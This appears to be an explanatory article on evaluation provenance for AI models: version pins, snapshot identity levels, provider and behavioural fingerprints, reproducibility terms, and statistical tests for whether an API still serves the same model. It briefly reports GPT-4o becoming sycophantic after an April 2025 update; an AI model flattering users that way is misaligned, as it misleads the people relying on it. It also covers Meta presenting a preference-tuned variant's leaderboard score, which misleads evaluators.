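# Evidence provenance in AI evaluation: version pins, model fingerprints, protocol names and reproducibility

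## What an evaluation citation has to identify

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes, academics and contractors run them too. Regulators, customers and other researchers who rely on the results seldom repeat the tests. They work from an *evaluation citation*, a statement that presents a result as evidence, with any details that let a reader find the result or repeat the test. The *provenance* of a result is the record of where it came from: the system, the test procedure, the scorer, the dates and the stored files.

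An invented example shows how much a citation can leave out. A developer writes, "Model M solves 4% of the cyber tasks," and cites this result to show that M stays under a 5% risk threshold. M solved 8 of the 200 hacking exercises the developer gave it. M is a hosted model, so customers send it requests over the internet while its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on the developer's servers.

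Many tests fit that sentence. "Model M" may be an *alias*, a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version, or a *snapshot*, a version with fixed weights. The developer may have switched the misuse filters off or left them on, in which case some of the 192 failures are refusals. The model may have had a command line, or only one text reply per task. "Solves" may mean success at the first attempt or at any of ten. The grader may have been a program that checked each answer for a secret string, or a *judge*, a language model that read the transcript and gave a verdict. Two options for each of these five choices make 32 tests, and their scores can differ widely. The number of attempts alone could put M over the threshold. If M had an independent 4% chance of solving each task at each attempt, it would solve about a third of the set in ten attempts, but if it always solved the same eight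 tasks and never the others, it would still score 4%.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case in which Meta's LLaMA 65B had two published scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because of differences in the software that ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the common practice of reducing a result to a model, a benchmark and a score. It traces the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH to accuracy on one part of MATH-500, which is one benchmark in a family of them. It also reports that a single model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources.

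### The score and its inputs

It helps to write a score as the output of a function:

$$y = f(s, p, g, t)$$

Here $s$ is the *configuration*, everything that shapes the system's behaviour: weights, system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), filters, tools, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. The *protocol* $p$ is the full test procedure: the task set and its version, prompts, tools, budgets, attempts, scoring rule and *harness*. The harness is the software that gives the model tasks, runs its actions and collects its outputs. The *grader* $g$ is the program, person or model that turns outputs into scores, and $t$ is the date.

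A citation needs the date $t$ mainly because nobody outside the provider knows $s$ completely. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed model may wrap the language model in hidden prompts, filters, web search and other parts that the provider can update, so two runs under one label may not be comparable. The date stands in for whatever the evaluator could not record. The paper says that an approximate version and a date can at least help readers see when they should definitely not assume the same behaviour.

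The function can also return different outputs for identical inputs, so $y$ is one draw from a distribution. Batzner and colleagues allow for this in their public database of results, which gives each run its own identifier and shows conflicting runs side by side.

To recover the inputs, a reviewer needs a record of six items. The entries for Model M are invented.

| Item | What it records | Entry for Model M |
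|---|---|---|
| Version pin | An identifier meant to keep pointing to one fixed version | The March snapshot, by its dated name |
| Fingerprint | Evidence of which system answered | The backend string that came with each response, plus a statistical profile of M's outputs from the same week |
| Protocol | The full procedure of the test | Version 1.2 of the 200 tasks, a named harness release, command-line access, one attempt per task |
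| Grader | Who or what assigned the scores | A script that looks for the secret string, run by the developer's own staff |
| Covered dates | When the tests ran, and the period for which the developer offers them as evidence | Runs from 9 to 13 March; offered for deployment until September |
| Artefacts | Stored objects that a reviewer can open | 200 transcripts, the task files and the scoring code |

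The version pin and the fingerprint both help identify $s$. The pin shows which system the evaluator requested, and the fingerprint is evidence of which one responded. Artefacts left by the run let a reader check the other entries. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a similar list from an engineering perspective, dividing an evaluation into identity, execution, scoring and claim review. A failure at any of these stages can change the reported value even though the model's saved weights stay the same.

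### What reviewers do with a result

A record that serves one kind of review may be useless for another. The least demanding task is locating the evidence, which means opening the log and confirming, for example, that it holds 200 attempts by the cited model, 8 of them successful. A reviewer needs the artefacts and a way to find them for this, but does not need access to the model.

A reviewer can use the same artefacts to re-score the stored outputs. Suppose the developer's script accepted only an exact match, and the transcripts show that Model M found the secret string in five more tasks but added a full stop. The reviewer could correct the script and get 13 of 200, or 6.5%, which is over the threshold, without querying the model again. The average alone would not have revealed the mistake. Batzner and colleagues support this kind of reanalysis with an optional companion file that can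 hold the prompt, output and score for every task.

Re-running the test means sending the 200 tasks to the model again, but with a hosted model this does not exactly repeat the original test. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, calls re-running a prompt next month "a new experiment". The recorder therefore separates modes that only read or score a stored record from modes that execute the recorded command again. In its "mocked" mode, the command runs but the model's replies come from the record. *Inference for Reasoning Models* likewise states that a complete run record makes a result auditable and rerunnable but does not make the execution deterministic. Sometimes a re-run is impossible. Michaelov and colleagues note that two versions of GPT-3.5 used in an earlier study of changing model behaviour are no longer available. Once a provider retires a hosted model,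 the stored outputs may be the only remaining evidence about it.

A reviewer may also test the same claim by another method, such as writing new tasks or measuring how much the model helps human novices. For this, the reviewer needs a clear statement of the claim and access to the right system, but hardly any of the original evaluation's artefacts.

The words for a successful check are a known source of confusion. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions of reproducibility and replicability from six contexts and finds them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, even exchanged its own definitions of the two, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A badge from April 2020 and a badge from June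 2020 can carry the same word in different senses. The convention used here is ACM's current one:

- **Repeatability:** the same team obtains the same result again with the same setup.
- **Reproducibility:** a different team obtains the same result with the original team's artefacts and setup.
- **Replicability:** a different team obtains the same result with artefacts that it developed independently.

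Even under this convention, "reproduce" is ambiguous. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* counts raw data among a study's artefacts, so a team that re-scored M's transcripts and a team that re-ran all 200 tasks could both claim to have reproduced the 4%. The US National Academies' definition, which *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) presents alongside ACM's, ties reproducibility to the original data and code and also seems to allow both claims. But the fuller wording that ACM adopted in 2020 specifies the same measuring system, the same operating conditions and multiple trials, which suggests a fresh run. It is safer to use "reproduce" only for a fresh run and "re-score" for scoring existing transcripts again.

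*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) applies definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, to language technology. Metrology defines repeatability and reproducibility as degrees of precision under stated conditions, so calling a result reproducible means little until someone lists what changed between the runs and what stayed the same.

### Identifier and referent

To re-run a test, a reviewer has to reach the system that the developer tested. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) distinguish an *identifier*, such as the name "Model M", from its *referent*, the specific configuration to which the name leads. A *resolution* $r$ maps an identifier $i$ to a configuration, or to nothing (written $\bot$) when the identifier no longer works. For a hosted model, the provider's routing performs this mapping.

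Whether an identifier is stable depends on the context $C$ in which people use it, which may be a period, a jurisdiction, a group of users, or some combination. Ristea and Mavroudis define *referential stability* as a relation between $r$, $i$ and $C$: $\text{stable}(r, i, C)$ holds if $r(i; c)$ is the same for every observation $c$ in $C$. A claim is *bound* for use in $C$ if $\text{stable}(r, i, C)$ holds and $r(i) \neq \bot$. Otherwise it is *unbound*, meaning that a later reader has no reliable way to get from the identifier back to the configuration that the evaluator tested. The condition $r(i) \neq \bot$ excludes retired models, whose names consistently resolve to nothing and would otherwise count as stable.

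Customers who request "Model M" might all get one configuration during a given week but several over a year. Because binding depends on context, a citation of "Model M" could then be bound for an incident review that covers that week and unbound for an annual licence. Customers in two countries might also get different filters on the same afternoon.

Git, a system for tracking versions of code, has identifiers that differ in stability. A branch is a name designed to move to each new commit (a saved state of the code). A tag marks a fixed point such as a release, but people can move or delete it, so it stays fixed only by convention. A commit hash is a *content hash*, a short value computed from the stored content, so any change to the content gives a different hash.

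A model alias is like a Git branch, since the provider can point it to a newer version. A snapshot name is like a tag, which stays fixed only as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change it. Even if the weights stay the same, the provider can change the filters and serving software. Hosted models normally have no equivalent of a commit hash, and Ristea and Mavroudis found in their own survey that the backend strings OpenAI returned with its responses were not stable references.

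The word "same" is the weak point in the definition. Read strictly, it leaves almost every claim about a hosted model unbound, because replacing a server changes the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis relax this in their definition of failure, which requires two "materially different" configurations, and they count anything that may materially affect the evaluated behaviour as part of the configuration. Someone still has to determine which changes are material. For Model M, a new misuse filter plainly matters and a rack of identical chips presumably does not. An update to the serving software might or might not matter, and a developer that needs to stay under a threshold has a conflict of interest in deciding.

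### True but unbound, bound but invalid

Suppose that Model M's developer ran the 200 tasks through the alias in March and correctly counted 8 successes, then redirected the alias to a newer snapshot in April. The March claim is still true of the configuration that the developer tested. But a reviewer who repeats the test in May gets 30 successes, or 15%, and cannot tell whether the developer miscounted, her harness differs from the developer's, or the system has changed. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, any such claim contains a substantive assertion, that some configuration was tested and had the property, and a referential one, that people who use the name in the intended context reach that configuration. After the redirect, only the substantive assertion is true.

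In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the change to a training update and rolled it back within four days. The model was labeled "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell from the label whether their findings still applied.

A bound claim can still be wrong. The developer could pin the snapshot, hash every file and publish all 200 transcripts, and still have a bad test. The harness might have cut off M's command line after ten seconds, or the exercises might have little to do with attacks on real networks. Even with good exercises, 8 successes in 200 are compatible with a true rate above 5%.

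Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, describe a measurement that was unusable despite careful records. They used a hosted language model as a judge to rank candidate solutions, and fixed in advance how consistent its rankings had to be. Every request arrived, every request body matched its planned hash, and the recorded metadata never varied. Yet when they sent byte-identical requests the next day, the rankings agreed at 0.78, below the required 0.99, and the campaign ended. Their records let them rule out altered requests and failed deliveries as the cause, which they could not have done from a score alone.

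Much of the demand for good citations comes from *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to British nuclear regulation in 1965 and stresses that a safety case should follow a system from development to decommissioning. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) drafts a safety case for a claim like the Model M developer's, that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. It breaks the claim down into ways an attacker could use the model, then test tasks that stand in for those attacks, then results, with a separate claim that the tasks are representative. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical risk threshold, which they think nobody can yet evaluate reliably; Model M's 5% is a simplification.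 A reviewer who cannot run the tests has to rely on citations for the results. If a citation does not lead to the system that the developer means to deploy, she has a *defeater*, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

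## Version pins: which system was tested

A reviewer who wants to find the tested system again starts from the version pin. Evaluators use anything from a brand name to a page of settings as a pin, and most of these identify the system less precisely than they appear to.

| Kind of pin | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | "GPT-4o" | The product line | Which version answered, and everything around it |
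| Alias | `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The newest snapshot on the day of the request | Where the name will lead later |
| Snapshot | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | The weights, if the provider keeps its promise | Filters, routing, serving software |
| Hash of downloaded weights | A SHA-256 value for the files | The exact weights | Prompts, settings, software, hardware |
| Full configuration record | A snapshot or hash plus a list of settings | Whatever the evaluator could see and wrote down | Whatever the provider keeps hidden |

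The form of a model name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same form but is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the date from its model IDs with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says it is a common misconception that the newer names are moving pointers. A citation should therefore state which kind of name it uses.

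Outsiders may not know exactly when an alias moves. According to an older edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*, aliases moved to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of its release. An evaluator who used an alias during that week cannot tell from the date which snapshot answered, but the response may include the snapshot's name. When Zhu and Zhang requested `gpt-4.1` from OpenAI, every response included the dated snapshot name `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. They recommend logging the returned name on every call, because otherwise the records will not show that an alias moved.

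Anthropic confirms that updates to the service around a snapshot (its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic) occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior" under a fixed ID. The same page promises not to change the "weights or configuration" of an existing ID, so Anthropic must mean something narrower by "configuration" than we do here. A change that is minor across all of a provider's traffic could still be large for one test. For example, if a revised misuse filter blocked 4 of Model M's 8 successes, the model's score would halve, while most customers would notice no difference.

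Anyone can check downloadable weights without relying on the provider's word, by computing a content hash of the files and comparing it with the published value. Michaelov and colleagues regard a known version of an open-weight model as fixed by definition, but they still advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded it and to keep a copy, because the publisher may update or withdraw the files. They also list factors the hash does not cover, including hardware, software versions and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Meta advertises in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that its Llama 4 Scout model fits on a single graphics processor with four-bit quantization. A user who runs it that way has different weight values in memory from one who runs it at full precision, but both will call the model Llama 4 Scout. An evaluator who rents an open-weight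 model from a hosting company has no files to hash, and Ristea and Mavroudis warn that such a host may serve a quantized or substituted model while claiming that it is equivalent.

A full configuration record also includes the system prompt, reasoning effort (how much the model may think before it answers), filters, tools, sampling settings, region and host. TAIRC's *Version Drift*, a newsletter essay on reusing old evaluations, suggests publishing a hash of any instructions that must stay secret. Later readers could then check, without seeing the instructions, whether they had changed. Some model IDs already contain part of this information. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, for example, certain Claude IDs have a prefix such as `us.` or `global.`, which relates to the regions that serve the request.

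Outside evaluators can complete only part of such a record. Michaelov and colleagues point out that providers keep prompts and filters hidden and generally do not state how they sample words from the model's probabilities. The settings an evaluator chooses may also not take effect. Zhu and Zhang checked whether providers applied the parameters in their requests and found four contradictions between the documentation and what happened. In one case, a model exceeded a supposedly hard limit on output length 39-fold. One provider refused a temperature of 0, the setting for minimum randomness, and accepted only 0.6. It makes sense for a record to separate what the evaluator requested from what the responses confirmed.

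### Three levels of snapshot identity

Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation report its level of snapshot identity, alongside the temperature. They define three levels by the claim that each permits:

- **L0, a model name only.** The evaluator can describe the visible behaviour of that endpoint during one period of observation.
- **L1, a snapshot or deployment ID that the provider has pinned.** The evaluator can also claim that the weights were fixed, but not that identical requests will get identical answers.
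- **L2, a hash of self-hosted weights, with a pinned hardware class, a pinned software version and deterministic serving code.** The evaluator can claim that repeated requests agree far more often than on a shared service, as long as the server is quiet. Exact agreement still needs checking.

At L0, the developer of Model M could say that something called Model M solved 8 of 200 tasks between 9 and 13 March. At L1, it could say that the March snapshot did so, with whatever filters and serving software were running that week. An outside reviewer cannot reach L2 with a hosted model, but the developer could, because it has the weights and the servers.

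The evidence for L2 is thin. Zhu and Zhang tested one model on one software stack, found that heavy load brought back much of the disagreement, and could not recover the graphics driver's version for their own record. The boundary between L0 and L1 is also less clear than it appears in the list. Zhu and Zhang class both of their failed campaigns as L0, even though the replayed requests went to a dated model name. Plausibly, a date alone is not enough for L1, and the provider must also have committed to keeping the weights fixed under that name.

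The levels describe how stable a model is as a measuring instrument. They don't cover the system prompt, filters or reasoning effort, so a result could qualify for L2 and still omit settings that determine the score. A citation therefore needs the configuration record as well as the level.

### One name, several systems

Within a week in April 2025, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT meant the old model, an over-agreeable new model, the new model with a revised system prompt, and the old model again. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, and the rollback took around 24 hours.

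Adding a date to the name helps, but it does not distinguish all of these versions. During the rollout and the rollback, two users could presumably have reached different models at the same time. Someone who tested on Sunday night would need to know the hour. OpenAI also says it tests promising updates on a small number of users before launch, so some people may have used the new model before 24 April.

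Michaelov and colleagues list three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. All three predate the April update, so none of their names can refer to it. A researcher who measured flattery in ChatGPT that weekend could cite little more than a product name and a time. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, identified the restored system only as "an earlier version". If OpenAI restored that version unchanged, a finding from early April stopped applying to ChatGPT for several days and then applied again.

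A better version pin would have helped people describe the problem, but it would not have prevented the launch, because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and its other offline evaluations generally looked good.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a case with more at stake for regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States responded. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. Without knowing both, a regulator cannot test the repaired system against the faulty one.

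Llama 4 Maverick shows that an exact pin can still mislead. Visitors to the website LMArena compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a chess-style rating. When Meta announced Maverick on 5 April 2025, it praised the model's ratio of performance to cost and cited a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Meta also invited readers to download Maverick, but the downloadable weights were not the ones LMArena had rated. The rated entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which LMArena called a model customised for human preference. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

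Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version that could be "way at the top" (excerpted in Willison, 2025). The released model did not have this tuning and ranked lower. The Decoder's *Meta’s Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that several testers had also found large differences between the LMArena results and the model's performance elsewhere.

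Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry correctly. The word "experimental" in Meta's announcement was also accurate, but Meta did not state plainly that the result did not apply to the model people could download. A citation has to identify both the system tested and the system readers are supposed to draw conclusions about, and make clear whether they are the same.

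In December 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested a system that OpenAI presented as o3. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a score of 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the system ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize added a note about the difference to the top of the December page and ran the tests again. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize kept that run off the leaderboard.

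ARC Prize lists five differences between the systems. The released o3 was a different model, accepted images, had less compute at test time, and had been fine-tuned for chat and product use. The training data also differed, because OpenAI had trained the preview on part of the benchmark. The December page describes that part as 75% of the public training set, while the April page describes it as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include more data. With so many differences, nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop from 75.7% to 53%.

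The setting name "o3 low" could mean either the December run with 6 samples, which ARC Prize later called low compute, or the April run at low reasoning effort. The first scored about 76% and the second 41%.

### A changed score and its cause

Whether a hosted model had changed while keeping the same name became a prominent question in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because outsiders could not see when or how OpenAI updated them. The March version of GPT-4 distinguished prime from composite numbers with 84% accuracy, and the June version did much worse. A summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, reports that GPT-4's rate of helpful replies to sensitive questions fell to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. Code from both models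 ran less often in June, but both did slightly better on visual puzzles.

In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining, though some headlines concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the headline reading of a study of GPT-4. A model gets most of its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models, so developers do not repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly and strongly affects how the model behaves. Capabilities should therefore stay largely the same while behaviour varies, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the study's results fitted this pattern.

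Their best example was the prime number test, in which all 500 numbers were prime, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the first looked excellent and the second terrible, though neither was working out the answer. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded in their October slides that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit it.

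The 84% does not quite fit this account, because a model that almost always answers "prime" should score close to 100% on a set of primes. The critique also mentions four tasks, while the abstract that gives the 84% lists seven. The figure and the critique seem to concern different versions of the paper, so the paper's title, like a model alias, does not identify a single version.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing about the prime numbers. It is weaker as a general rule, because it assumes that the provider has not put a newly pre-trained model behind the old name, and outsiders cannot check that. A company whose software broke in June had a real problem whether GPT-4 had lost capability or only changed its behaviour. The distinction matters more to a reviewer of Model M, because if M fails most of the hacking exercises due to how it tends to respond, a slightly different prompt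 might bring out abilities that the 4% does not reflect.

TAIRC recommends that outside evaluators report a change without inventing a cause. They can say that performance declined on a given task under given conditions, but usually not that the provider damaged the model's reasoning. The score may have changed because of new weights, new settings, a rebuilt search index or a corrected scoring script. According to Anthropic's documentation, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a pinned model's behaviour changes unexpectedly, but applying that to any particular case is still a guess.

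A working pin lets a reviewer rule out some causes of a discrepancy. Suppose again that she gets 30 successes through the alias in May, while the developer got 8 in March. She can score the March transcripts with her own script, and if she also counts 8, scoring probably doesn't explain the difference. She can then run her harness on the pinned March snapshot. A result near 8 would suggest that the alias now points to a different system, while a result near 30 would suggest that the difference comes from her harness or the service around the snapshot. She would not know in either case whether the weights or a filter had changed.

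### Testing an early checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. Developers have practical reasons to run safety tests on a checkpoint from before the release. If testing begins only when the final weights are ready, the developer has to delay the launch or shorten the tests. An early test can also find a problem while there is still time to correct it. Following Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, a developer could also argue that if dangerous abilities come mainly from pre-training, the last rounds of fine-tuning should hardly affect a cyber score.

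Most of this can justify testing early without showing that the early score describes the released model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that fine-tuning can both elicit and suppress capabilities. OpenAI reported that several changes in the GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It concluded that no launch is "small".

Model M's developer wants to show that M stays under a threshold, so testing a checkpoint stronger than the released model gives a safe overestimate, while testing a weaker one proves little. The o3 preview scored higher than the released o3 on ARC-AGI, so it would have given a safe overestimate in a test of whether o3 stayed under some limit on puzzle-solving. Nobody could have known that before testing the released model, since later checkpoints can also gain skills, tools or longer reasoning.

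TAIRC allows an earlier result to be reused only if the current system matches the tested one, or if someone supplies evidence that the change is immaterial to the tested use. For a checkpoint, that evidence could be a list of everything that changed before release, together with a re-run on the final version. A short re-run may miss a real change. Suppose M's early checkpoint scored 4% and the released model's true rate is 8%. If the developer re-ran 50 randomly chosen tasks, there would be about a 23% chance of seeing two or fewer successes and concluding that nothing had changed. With all 200 tasks, the chance of seeing eight or fewer is about 2%. For a test of this size, the reviewer can reasonably ask for a full re-run on the released weights.

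### Model M's pin

In the invented example, the developer tested the snapshot that it later released. The entry "the March snapshot, by its dated name" is short for the following record.

| Field | Entry | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Name requested | `model-m-2026-03-02`, a snapshot | Anyone with the logs |
| Name returned | The same name in every response | Anyone with the logs |
| Weights | SHA-256 hash, on file with the developer | The developer |
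| Relation to the release | Same weights as the version released on 23 March | The developer |
| System prompt | Hash published, text available to reviewers | A reviewer with the text |
| Reasoning effort | High, the maximum that customers can select | Anyone with the logs |
| Filters | Misuse filter off; on for customers | The developer |
| Tools | Command line, no web access | Anyone with the transcripts |
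| Sampling | Temperature 1, at most 100,000 tokens per task | The logs show the request only |
| Region and host | The developer's own servers, one US region | The developer |
| Serving software and hardware | Build number and chip type | The developer |

Five of the eleven entries depend on the developer's word alone. The filter entry matters most to anyone who repeats the test. A customer who requests `model-m-2026-03-02` gets the tested weights behind a filter that was off during the test, so she will probably see refusals and count fewer than 8 successes. She might then think that the developer had overstated M's abilities, unless she can see from the record that the 4% describes the unfiltered model and that she would need special access from the developer to check it.

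## Model fingerprints: checking which model answered

A reviewer needs a fingerprint to check which system answered, and the word has three meanings in this field. A *provider fingerprint* is a string that comes with each response and, according to the provider, identifies the backend configuration. A *behavioural fingerprint* is a statistical profile of a model's outputs, which anyone who can query the model can compile. Some people call the content hash of a weights file a fingerprint, but a hash does not show which file a provider's server has loaded.

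### Strings from the provider

OpenAI's provider fingerprint is a field called `system_fingerprint`, and OpenAI advised developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the backend had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the string could serve as a stable reference. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests. They used the same account and internet address, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random sampling) throughout. They collected 69,600 strings, 11,600 for each name.

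| Name requested | Share of the commonest string | Distinct strings |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

An evaluator who recorded one fingerprint would have had at most about a one-in-five chance of seeing it on another request, even to a dated snapshot.

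Nothing on the client side changed during the survey, so Ristea and Mavroudis attribute the variation to OpenAI's side, which includes the weights, serving software and hardware. The survey does not show that OpenAI changed the weights of `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` 163 times, or even once. OpenAI has not publicly documented exactly what the string encodes, and a new value could come from a new software build or a different group of machines. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated names do not correspond to one consistent serving configuration. That seems right if each string stands for a configuration, but a reviewer still wouldn't know whether any of the differences affected a test score.

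A large set of strings is more useful than a single one. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 strings with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, in which the alias pointed to the August version. A reviewer with a few thousand logged strings could therefore have worked out which snapshot answered. This check may not be possible for much longer, because OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses API.

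Zhu and Zhang compared the fingerprint field across four providers. They sent each provider the same 100 ranking requests in five sessions on each of two days, and checked how often the complete ranking came back unchanged. Mistral and Qwen never returned a fingerprint. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day, and they did not predict stability. Its rankings agreed 85.4% of the time when the fingerprints matched and 88.4% when they differed. DeepSeek always returned the same fingerprint, which gave the build, the quantization and a date, but its rankings agreed only 87.9% of the time.

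DeepSeek's string may have been accurate. Hosted models can answer identical requests differently even when their configuration hasn't changed, so one mismatched answer is poor evidence that the system has changed. A reviewer has to compare one large set of answers with another.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs match

Some behavioural methods are designed to identify the model behind an endpoint (an address that serves one model). According to Ristea and Mavroudis, LLMmap can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight specially written queries. But a reviewer of Model M usually wants to know whether the system she can reach now behaves like the one the developer tested. A method built to tell M from its competitors might not show this, because it might identify two configurations of one snapshot as "Model M".

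Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this second problem as a two-sample test. The auditor chooses a distribution $\pi$ of prompts and collects responses from a trusted reference and from the API. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that the two are equal:

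$$H_0:\ \pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x)$$

For an open-weight model, the auditor can produce the reference sample on her own machine. For a hosted model, she can use an earlier sample from the same API. The test then shows whether the API has changed since that sample was taken, but not whether it served the right model to begin with.

The auditor then needs a distance between the two samples. A *kernel* $k(z, z')$ is a score for how similar two responses are, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero if the responses answer different prompts. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

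$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(z_P, z_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z_Q, z_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_P, z_Q)]$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, two responses are on average equally similar whether both come from $P$, both come from $Q$, or one comes from each, so the three terms cancel.

In an invented example, a single prompt asks Model M to call a coin toss, and $k$ is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. M calls heads 8 times out of 10 in March and 3 times out of 10 in May. Pairing each March answer with the other nine gives 90 ordered pairs, of which 58 match (0.644). The same pairing for May gives 48 matches out of 90 (0.533). Pairing each March answer with each May answer gives 38 matches out of 100 (0.38). The estimated MMD is $0.644 + 0.533 - 2 \times 0.38 = 0.418$.

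To judge whether 0.418 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test. She pools the 20 answers, then many times shuffles them into two new groups of ten and recalculates the MMD. If the month made no difference, the real grouping should look like any other shuffle. About 7% of the possible shuffles give a value of 0.418 or more, so the p-value is 0.07 and she cannot reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level. If she had collected twice as many answers with the same proportions, 16 heads out of 20 and 6 out of 20, the p-value would have been about 0.004. The test on the small sample had low *power*, which is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. A non-significant result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

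Exact matching works when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare an AI agent's choices from a fixed list of tools, and with enough samples it can detect any difference in them. Long replies almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. This count can in principle miss some differences between distributions, but it needed far fewer samples than exact matching in their simulations. With 25 prompts of Wikipedia text and an average of 10 responses per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

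The test could also detect fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code for only 42 steps, and the test flagged the new version more than half the time on unrelated Wikipedia prompts. A reviewer of Model M may therefore be able to use a profile based on harmless text to detect an update that the provider aimed at something else.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 as differing from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of its Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together, and they state that the company did not see the results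 before publication.

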